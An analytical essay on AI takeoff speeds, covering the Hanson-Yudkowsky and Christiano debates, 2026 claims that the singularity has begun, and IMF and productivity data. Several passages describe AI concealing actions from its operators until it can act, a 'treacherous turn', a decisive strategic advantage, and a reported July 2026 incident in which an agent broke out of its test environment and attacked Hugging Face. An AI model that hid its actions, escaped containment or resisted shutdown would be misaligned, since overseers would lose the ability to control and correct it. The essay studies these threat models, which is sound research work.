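# Whether AI progress from 2023 to 2026 already counts as a slow takeoff

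## What slow and fast takeoff meant before 2020

Before 2020, people who worked on the risks of advanced AI disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world if it matched human ability and then went far beyond it. Some expected a "slow takeoff", in which AI would visibly remake whole industries at an accelerating pace, over a period of years, before any system could do everything a person can. Others expected a "fast takeoff", in which powerful systems would appear abruptly, with little economic upheaval beforehand. Whether AI progress from 2023 to 2026 is the early part of a slow takeoff depends a good deal on what the term means, and it combines several claims.

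Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, including the resulting change in the world. It starts around artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, and leads to superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosted much of the argument, sets the end point at a system able to "control the fate of civilization". The start is hard to date because computers match people at different tasks at different times. They beat the world chess champion long before they could write a passable essay, so two observers could easily date the start years apart.

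Much of the dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would design better machines than people could, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. He calls self-improvement "full" only when humans do none of the work.

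### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Good's scenario on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, self-propelled rise in capability. He expected it to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and to be local, happening inside one project while the rest of the world carried on. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), writing about the book, described the scenario as a spiral in which each AI builds a smarter one until the latest can take over the world.

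Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to savings. A constant investment in a bond yields a total that grows in proportion to time, y = mt. If the investor puts the returns into more bonds, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). Human researchers had already produced roughly exponential progress in technology with brains that stay about the same from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if the same curve continued once the machines being improved were doing the research. He expected that either improvements would fail to lead to further ones and the process would die out, or growth would run away. A pace that people could comfortably follow would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

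In the comments under the post, one reader objected that m in the equation can take any value, and that the equation doesn't distinguish fast values from slow ones. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he had disclaimed any quantitative forecast of the trajectory. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without tracing the path of whatever flies towards it, and that speeds convenient for humans make up a small part of the possible speeds. This is a fair point about a process picked at random, but it is weaker for one that human engineers start because, as one of the objectors also observed, the AI begins at the pace of human work and depends for a while on human industry for its parts.

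Self-improvement was only one of his reasons to expect a break. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, which "lightly" suggested to him that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few final changes to a design make it far more powerful. A successful AI might also expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or breaking into poorly defended computers, whereas the brains of human ancestors took some five million years to grow about fivefold. He expected the real foom to come when a system understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbooks.

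In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson argued that research on economic growth comes closer than any other growth research to the broad growth in capability that a foom requires, and that anyone forecasting AI should take their categories from it. He saw human history as a series of exponential eras, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. This view allows for a future era of very fast growth but makes it unlikely that one project would outrun all the others, since in an economy many people contribute improvements, which spread by trade and imitation.

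Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on a takeoff within hours. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), he noted that a two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10^15 serial operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window in which to expect the length of a process to fall. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson answered that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. By this point they were arguing about whether anyone outside the project would notice and be able to act, and the length of the takeoff mattered mainly because it affected that.

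### Bostrom's durations and Christiano's doublings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, without reference to the economy. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He also defined a "crossover" during the takeoff, the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

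Four years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff differently in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018). He based his definition on world output, the total value, adjusted for inflation, of the goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow in his sense if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual rate of around three percent.) Christiano thought the process would take only a few years, so Bostrom would have called it moderate rather than slow.

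Christiano argues for slow takeoff in two steps. First, before someone builds a remarkable technology, they or somebody else could usually have built a somewhat worse version. Second, a somewhat worse version of an extremely capable AI would still be enormously valuable, and would affect growth and military power nearly as much as the real thing. The same reasoning applies to the version before that one, so merely powerful AI would already have transformed the world by the time very powerful AI arrived. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds that British output followed a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution.

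Christiano granted that the pattern has exceptions, and he considered nuclear weapons the biggest. But he wanted those who expected a jump in AI to give a reason as good as the ones people could have given for expecting a jump with the bomb, and he did not find one. Recursive self-improvement did not persuade him, because a weaker system would also improve itself, earlier and more slowly. He saw no evidence that AGI depends on a single missing insight. He took the comparison with chimpanzees most seriously, but he answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering. The leap in those abilities between chimpanzees and humans is therefore weak evidence about the progress of engineers who aim at usefulness from the beginning.

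In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky commented on the essay line by line and stated the fast view more plainly than most writing from before 2020. He rejected the inference from "the precursor had 95 percent of the technology" to "the precursor had a large share of the impact". Chimpanzees, he argued, have nearly all of the human brain's design but have not got any part of the way to the Moon, and the Wright brothers' prototypes were not planes that flew somewhat more slowly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious, but a small gain in ability would let it hide all of them and act. He also argued that natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, a small design change must be able to produce a very wide gain, whatever the designer was aiming at.

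That last argument shows that such a change exists somewhere, but not that AI developers will reach it before they reach many less general but still very profitable systems. Yudkowsky also conceded that gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by repeated small corrections, follows the gradual path somewhat more than evolution did. Christiano's first step is close to a truism. His conclusion depends on the second step, the claim that the slightly worse system would also be nearly as useful. Neither man could settle the point from the history of other technologies, because each could find examples to support his view.

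Yudkowsky also objected to the growth rates that Christiano attributed to his opponents. Christiano said they expected annual growth to jump from 3 percent to 3000 percent, with no period of 30 percent growth in between. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI killed everyone, and never expected the economy to grow at 3000 percent.

### Why "slow" misleads

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI's impact on the world would climb for years before superintelligence arrived. In a fast takeoff, the impact would stay low and then rise sharply. If superintelligence arrived on the same date in both cases, AI would have the larger effect at every earlier moment in the slow takeoff. This is nearly the reverse of what an ordinary reader will take the term to mean, which is that powerful AI is a long way off or that there is little hurry.

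Yudkowsky thought the picture was unfair because it gives both views the same end date. People who expect the last stretch to be gradual usually also expect it to end later, so the slow line should start to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reach its own peak afterwards. He was right that the comparison depends on a shared end date. But even if the date moves, the slow view predicts more disruption in the years before AGI than the fast view does, and this is the first part of the slow view that events can test.

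Some people who expect a slow takeoff also dislike the term. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers will predictably take "slow" as a claim about when AGI will arrive. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reported that the researcher Tom Davidson considers the term a misnomer too. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

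### Four claims under one term

Everest's slope is continuous and steep, and this already separates two things that "slow takeoff" runs together. Davidson's framework needs a further separation, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* make at the outset: how quickly AI improves around the human level is one question, and how quickly its impact on the world increases is another. Add Christiano's doubling and there are four claims that a person may have in mind when they say that takeoff will be slow:

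1. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence lasts years, at least.
2. Capability rises continuously, without single steps worth many years of earlier progress.
3. AI has very large economic effects before AGI exists.
4. World output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

Christiano argues in his essay that if AI improves without jumps, and if each slightly worse system is nearly as useful as the next, then large economic effects come before AGI, and that if those effects are large enough, they show up as a four-year doubling of output. Each of these conditions can fail. Yudkowsky's two-year foom would satisfy the claim about duration but begin with a sudden jump. Large economic effects also need not double measured output. If AI made half of what people buy ten times cheaper and left the price of the other half unchanged,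 the same basket of goods would cost 55 percent of what it did. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over 50 percent, because the other half would cost the same as before. Life in the two cases might differ enormously, but an output figure built on that basket would be nearly the same in both.

For the years since 2023, the most important distinction is between continuous progress in capability and economic effects, because AI can improve steadily for years with almost no effect on the economy. Suppose a company releases a new model every month, and each makes 10 percent fewer mistakes than the last. The jobs employers want done take fifty steps, one mistake ruins the job, and checking the work costs as much as doing it, so nobody buys the model until it completes 95 percent of jobs. A model that gets 98 percent of steps right still ruins almost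 two jobs in three, and to complete 95 percent of jobs it must get 99.9 percent of steps right. If the first model makes an error in every tenth step, the company takes about 44 months to reach that level, and its error rate never drops suddenly. During that time it sells almost nothing, and world output grows at its usual three percent a year. The first model to reach that level can do any cognitive job a person can. Instead of selling it, the company sets copies of it to work on AI research and has a superintelligence within a year.

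In this story capability improves continuously, but AI has no large economic effect before AGI and no four-year doubling of world output comes first, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. The story deliberately leaves out that real employers buy imperfect help when it is easy to check. A smooth chart of test scores can't show how much this happens in practice. Evidence that AI has improved without jumps therefore supports the claim about continuity, but it supports the economic claims only with a further premise about how useful the intermediate systems are.

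### Why the answer mattered

Both camps cared mainly about alignment, the problem of building AI that pursues the aims its makers intend, and the speed of takeoff affected what to do about it. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* explains that if takeoff is fast, the danger will look no more obvious later than it does now, so people should work on the hard technical questions at once. If takeoff is slow, the situation will look very different by the time it becomes critical, and work on governance and capable institutions is more likely to help. The main issue was how much warning people would get. In Christiano's view, policymakers would see the transformation well before the most dangerous systems existed, although he cautioned that with only a few years and a rapidly changing world, they could still easily fail.

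A second concern was the number of actors. A foom inside one project gives that project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, and the outcome then depends almost entirely on the first such system's goals. Hanson warned Yudkowsky that many people would see building an AI meant to take over the world as an act of war against them. With a gradual rise, several firms and states are likely to stay close to the front. Power is then more spread out, but some of the competing systems may be unaligned. The safe ones have to hold their own against them, which leaves little room for safety measures that make a system much less capable.

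People also hoped that a slow takeoff would let them learn from smaller failures. The textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers now find a jailbreak and fix it in the next version. In a slow takeoff they might be able to keep doing this, but in a fast one they might have to close every such hole before deployment, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely. The wiki page *Importance of knowing about AI takeoff* contrasts "warning shots" with a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Anyone who expects a treacherous turn has to understand alignment in theory beforehand, because experience will come too late.

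A slow takeoff is not clearly safer in this respect. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* accepts that experiments on weaker precursors are an advantage, but argues that gradual progress offers no definite moment to stop and ask whether going ahead could be catastrophic, as there was with the first atomic bomb and the particle accelerators at CERN. Researchers may take each small step without reassessing the risk. Yudkowsky doubted that warnings would do much even when they came. He wrote in 2021 that governments had watched Covid spread in fairly predictable waves, and regulators had kept to their leisurely pace. He also expected early AI failures to be hard to recognise: when a system first learns to avoid behaviour its operators would object to, they will most likely be pleased with it.

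## What it means to say that a takeoff has started

By the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies were telling the public that the transition was under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025) that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can escape. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). The singularity is an older name for the point at which machines more intelligent than people take over technical progress.

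Altman's essay describes several self-reinforcing loops. People use AI tools in research, including AI research, which leads to better tools. He mentions scientists who said they were two or three times as productive as before. Revenue from AI also pays for the chips and data centres that run more capable AI. Later, he expects, robots will dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres, until the cost of intelligence falls to near the cost of electricity. Only the first two loops existed when he wrote. He distinguishes the existing arrangement from an AI updating its own code with no human involved, and calls it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

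"Larval" is a fair word, but it also fits much older feedback loops. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and sales of one generation of chips have long paid for the factories that make the next. If such loops are enough for a takeoff, it started well before ChatGPT.

### Whether Altman changed the meaning of the word

Shivam objects in *AI singularity explained* that Altman's July remark was a claim about a word and had little to do with any new capability. The word's older meaning was Good's intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge later described the result of that explosion as a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, because whatever is shaping it is no longer human. Altman's singularity begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal. Others in the industry used the word differently. Demis Hassabis, who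 runs Google DeepMind, spoke in May 2026 of standing in the "foothills of the singularity" and regarded the AI agents of the time as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk said in July that the singularity had arrived. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

When a takeoff starts depends on the definition. Fortune (2025), in discussing Altman's essay, defined takeoff as the moment AI begins to improve itself, and placed him in the slow, or at least "slowish", camp. Most of the older debate puts the start around AGI, and by that definition, progress before AGI at most leads up to a takeoff.

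Altman is free to redefine "singularity", but his new sense seems to exclude nothing. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that each new AI capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. A year of little change would also fit, since a gentle singularity is supposed to feel ordinary to the people living through it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through several definitions, including Good's machine that far surpasses every human and Ray Kurzweil's merging of people with AI, and found that the world of 2026 met none of them. Some of his evidence only weakly supports that conclusion. He points to employers who cut staff because of AI and then quietly hired again. This is good evidence that they overrated the AI they had, but the same thing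 could easily happen in the first years of a real takeoff.

In a speech at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defined the singularity as a drastic increase in the pace of science and technology as a whole, and said that it has begun (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). His evidence is mostly that AI can now propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, design viruses from scratch, and operate laboratory equipment remotely. None of this measures how fast science is moving, and Clark himself expects the general speed-up in the coming years, so by his own definition he is making a forecast. He also describes a trend that could test it. For half a century, he says, research productivity has fallen in most countries while the number of researchers has grown, so a sustained rise in what each researcher produces would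 reverse the trend.

### An exponential curve has no first moment

Altman also wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". He meant this as reassurance, but it makes his claim about the start very hard to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI grows exponentially, y(t) = y₀e^(kt). After a further s years it is y(t + s) = e^(ks) · y(t), which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. If the measure doubles every year, it will be 32 times today's level in five years, and it was a thirty-second of today's level five years ago. The same ratios held ten years earlier. An observer anywhere on the curve can therefore say that the steep part is just beginning, with as much justification as an observer at any other point.

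A curve that grows faster than an exponential has no natural beginning either. For example, y = C/(T − t) goes to infinity at time T, so it has a mathematical singularity and a natural end date. But its growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is 10 percent a year when ten years remain, 20 percent when five remain and 100 percent when one remains. The rate rises smoothly along the whole curve, with no jump that could mark the start of a takeoff.

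To say that a takeoff has started, we therefore need a threshold from somewhere else. The threshold could be a change in the growth rate, a level that somebody has a reason to care about, or a change in what drives the growth.

### Where the line could go

The least demanding threshold is growth above the earlier trend. To apply it, one has to choose a measure and a baseline, then wait to see whether the faster growth lasts. Suppose a measure that used to double every twelve months starts doubling every eight. After one year it has grown 2.8-fold instead of twofold, which puts it six months ahead of the old trend. One unusually good model could account for that. After three years it is eighteen months ahead, and luck is a much less likely explanation. This threshold can therefore be met and confirmed within a few years, but meeting it means little, because railways and the web also grew faster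 than what came before them.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model sets a more ambitious threshold. It measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily perform 100 percent. "Readily" means that a business could hand the task to AI at a profit after less than a year of reorganising its work. The measure is about what AI could do, so slow adoption does not delay the start. Fixing the weights at 2020 values prevents tasks from losing weight as AI masters them and makes them very cheap. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the span in Davidson's work as four years, one more than Alexander's three, perhaps because the four years include the further step to superhuman systems.

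Davidson had to start measuring takeoff somewhere, and thresholds other than 20 percent would also have worked. If, for illustration, the share of tasks doubled at a steady rate (which his model does not assume), going from 20 to 100 percent in three years would mean doubling about every fifteen and a half months. Measured from 5 percent, the same takeoff would last about five and a half years. Careful people could also disagree for years about whether AI had reached 20 percent, because nobody has a full list of cognitive tasks with prices attached.

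*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. Full automation of coding may come later than Davidson's milestone, because an AI that could take over a fifth of the work in every office might still need human programmers.

A self-sustaining loop is a different kind of threshold because it concerns what drives the growth. Shivam thinks that recursive self-improvement can in principle be checked, since a system either is or isn't improving its successor without a human directing the work. In practice, people hand over the work piece by piece. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that self-improvement doesn't start at one particular minute, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. At that point, people are increasingly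 out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and there is reason to expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. The last condition is a prediction, so evidence of a speed-up alone does not meet this threshold. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) cites a November report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, on AI's contribution to progress at Anthropic. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) makes the sceptic's case.

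The most demanding of the four is a point of no return, which Mowshowitz defines as the point after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. He distinguishes this from a visible AI takeover, because people might lose the ability to change course before they could see that they had lost it. Taken literally, Altman's "event horizon" is such a point. But his essay goes on to recommend that people first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, within bounds that society decides. That advice would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Perhaps he meant only that superintelligence will come, and that people can still influence what it is like.

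People who deny that this point has passed usually argue that humans can still switch AI off. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Marcus likewise says that people can switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. His explanation weakens the argument, because if every company and government that could switch AI off has a strong motive never to do so, people may be physically able to stop but unable to in practice, and Mowshowitz's definition is about what people can do in practice.

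### Two technologies with the same first five years

Two technologies could each start with an economic value of 1 and double in value every year, reaching 32 in year five. The first then runs into limits and levels off at 320, which we can suppose is the scale of the internet. This is a large and permanent change in how people live. The second keeps doubling, reaching 1,024 in year ten and 32,768 in year fifteen, by which time it does nearly all the world's cognitive work.

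Growth that eventually levels off would be hard to tell apart from exponential growth early on, even if it had already begun to slow. In the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate is k(1 − y/K), where k is the original rate, y is the technology's current level and K is its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the technology is still growing at nine tenths of its original rate, a difference that would easily get lost in noisy data.

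The plateau is a realistic possibility. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares AI with the web, which spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines and wanted what the web could offer. Some of what AI needed also existed before ChatGPT. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. There were enormous quantities of digital text to train on, and most office work had already moved onto computers. Since the beginning of 2022, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold. Some of that growth came from converting existing resources such as factories, which can be done only once. A second thousandfold rise would depend much more on building new plants and power stations. We should therefore expect five years of steep growth if AI has a stock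 of existing resources to use up, whether or not growth can continue after that.

The two cases are a fairly good test of the thresholds. Both technologies beat the earlier trend by year five, so anyone who uses that threshold has to say that a takeoff had started in both, including the one that turned out like the internet. Davidson's threshold doesn't distinguish them either. By year five, either both have passed 20 percent or neither has, and if both have, the first may stay at 30 percent, in which case its takeoff would have started but never finished. His figure of three or four years is an estimate of how long AI takes to go from 20 to 100 percent in a model that assumes it gets there, so it isn't evidence that it will.

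The loop can distinguish technologies with the same curve, because different things may be driving their progress. Perhaps investors and converted factories drove the first technology, while AIs doing AI research drove the second. An investigator in year five could then find a difference by looking inside the laboratories. But she might find none if the second technology's loop becomes self-sustaining only in year seven, or if the first has a real loop that weakens as the remaining research problems get harder. The point of no return could also be years away in both cases.

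### Whether only hindsight can settle it

It is true that the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, but nobody could have known this in 1618, and it would have been false if the fighting had stopped after two years. The philosopher Arthur Danto called such statements narrative sentences, meaning that they describe an event by referring to a later one. "A takeoff was under way in year five" can be a statement of this kind. If it means that year five was an early part of a transition that went all the way to superintelligence, it is true of the second technology and false of the first, even if the two were identical in year five, so no amount of data from that year could show whether it is true.

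Rational Optimist Society's *Has the singularity begun?* quotes Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, as thinking that people will look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. Worded this way, his claim explicitly depends on what happens later. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Marcus doubts that our descendants will pick out any single moment.

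Under Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, nobody can know that a given year was the first of the four-year doubling until at least three more years have passed. Someone who says during that first year that a slow takeoff is happening is making a prediction, which may turn out to be right.

The sentence can also be understood in a way that doesn't depend on whether the takeoff finishes. A woman who is hit by a car halfway across a road was crossing it, because she would have reached the other side if nothing had interfered. A woman who walks to the middle only to pick up a glove was not crossing it, even though she got just as far. Similarly, a takeoff could have been under way in year five and then failed to finish because of a war, say, or because governments agreed to stop. It would not have been under way if progress came only from using up a stock of easily obtained inputs, with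 nothing to take it further.

The answer to the question about hindsight is yes if "takeoff" means the completed transition, and no if it means a process that was heading there. The second reading is more useful to anybody who has to act in year five, and it makes the loop matter much more than the height or steepness of the curve. It is harder to apply than it looks because it requires knowing where a process would lead if left alone, and people who agree about everything AI can do today disagree about that. Mowshowitz applies this to planning in advice written in November 2026. He says a plan is bad if it needs the decisive events to come later than 2027, or if it needs them to come in 2027 and has no fallback.

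## Has world output begun to accelerate?

By late 2026 world output had not begun to accelerate. It grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and in October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, which is about normal. These figures don't rule out a slow takeoff, which Christiano defines as one in which output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, because neither doubling has happened. But they do limit how soon a one-year doubling could come in a slow takeoff.

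### What a four-year doubling requires

Christiano expected "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. He expected the same pattern on other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. At a constant annual rate, doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9 percent a year, doubling in four years about 19 percent, and doubling in two years about 41 percent. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

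Under this definition, growth can speed up very sharply and the takeoff still counts as slow. Suppose the growth rate doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, so that growth in the last five years is 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent. Output multiplies by 2.24 over the four years before the final one, so the takeoff is slow. If the growth rate triples every year instead, going from 3.7 to 11, 33 and 100 percent, output multiplies by only about 1.6 over the four years before the final one, so the takeoff is fast. The dividing line is a growth rate that multiplies by about 2.2 each year. Even in the slow case, the economy takes about five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

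In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts checked whether anything faster than this would break with history. It looked for periods when world output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or less, using estimates that reach back into prehistory, most of them compiled by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. It found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, it doubled in six thousand years, whereas at the pace of the preceding period a doubling would have taken around 45,000. The three centuries after 1300 nearly qualify, because output doubled then and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. They fall short because output had doubled within the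 1,200 years that ended in 1200, before a long decline.

The Industrial Revolution is not among the exceptions, so by this test it was a slow takeoff. The evidence for the two exceptions is thin, because nobody recorded world output in 4000 BC and a series with one estimate every few thousand years can easily miss an intermediate doubling. If the farming exception is real, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense has happened at least once. In a later online discussion, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30 percent. He also said that he had meant the threshold to be faster than any precedent, but that it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

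### World growth during the AI boom

At the April 2026 release of the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that world growth had been steady at around 3.3 percent in recent years, but that the war in the Middle East had stopped the momentum. The October forecast was 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

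The war seems to have slowed growth too little to be hiding an acceleration. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, and the IMF assumes that oil will cost 41 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. But Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF estimates the net damage to world growth at only about 0.3 percentage points, after other producers raised output and countries drew on their stocks. Adding those 0.3 points back would bring 2026 growth to 3.4 percent, slightly below the 2025 figure.

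AI already affects the figures, mostly through construction and equipment. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that investment in AI infrastructure led the IMF to raise its forecasts for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The United States gains less than its spending suggests because it imports much of the equipment. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts American growth in the first half of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.75 percent, despite double-digit increases in business spending on technology equipment and intellectual property. The IMF said growth "is being reallocated across countries" according to how much the war hurts them and how much AI demand helps them. In October, 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of world growth, compared with 54 in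 April.

A new data centre adds to output in the year a company builds it, even if the AI that runs there never makes anybody more productive. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) therefore warns that output figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution. The figures can also understate its wider effect, partly because companies record much of the cost of training models as a current expense instead of an investment, so the accounts omit an asset that may be useful for years. Neither error could hide a doubling of world output in four years, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year. To measure that as 3 percent, statisticians would have to miss new production worth about a sixth of the world economy every year.

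### The evidence from American productivity

Economists looking for an early effect of AI usually turn to labour productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, claimed to have found such an effect. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. The evidence came from a government revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had still grown at a healthy pace, so the revision implied higher productivity because fewer workers had produced the same output.

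Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "J-curve". When a general-purpose technology arrives, firms spend years on equipment, training and reorganisation before they gain much from it, so productivity falls at first and rises later. He thinks the United States is moving from this investment phase to what he calls the harvest phase. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in US data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms, though he allowed that there might be a J-curve. The J-curve is hard to test because it predicts weak productivity early on and stronger productivity later, so neither a flat year nor a good one counts against it.

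A rise in productivity also doesn't prove that AI caused it. Output per hour can rise because firms have better software, because they lay off their least productive workers, or because they are shedding staff they overhired in the pandemic. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics offered more specific evidence that AI was a cause. In the information and communication industries, output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and the job cuts continued even as those industries boomed, which makes overhiring a less convincing explanation. His argument is reasonable, but it covers only one part of the economy, where AI tools should have the earliest effect.

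Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth, and later data have not strengthened his case much. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, productivity rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The higher figure in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) is the annualised rate for the latest quarter, but single quarters are erratic, and the bureau had just revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Growth has clearly improved over a longer period, averaging 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused all of it. If AI had recently added much more, growth in the latest year should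 be higher than the average since 2019, but it is about the same.

The economist Nick Bloom and his co-authors surveyed 6,000 executives through central banks (summarised in Princeton 2026). About 70 percent of the firms use AI, but the executives report little impact on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expect AI to double productivity growth over the next three. That forecast may reflect enthusiasm more than knowledge. Their report of little impact so far is more credible, because executives have an obvious motive to say that their AI spending has paid off.

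Suppose, though, that Brynjolfsson is right, that AI is responsible for the whole improvement, and that it lasts. Productivity would then double in 26 years instead of 50. This would be excellent for living standards, but growth would still be a small fraction of the rate needed for a four-year doubling.

Brynjolfsson's lab also runs a Takeoff Tracker, which monitors twelve indicators for signs of explosive growth in the United States. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains the method. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, hold the trend flat at its 2010 level, and simulate the years after 2019 with only the usual fluctuations. If the actual figure is higher than 80 percent of the simulated ones, they count it as mild evidence of takeoff, and if higher than 95 percent, as strong evidence. They count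 a figure in the lowest fifth as evidence against takeoff.

In June 2026 the tracker gave these ratings:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild evidence | Electricity generation; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research |
| Neutral | Output growth; labour productivity; total factor productivity; real interest rates; primary energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
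| Evidence against | None |

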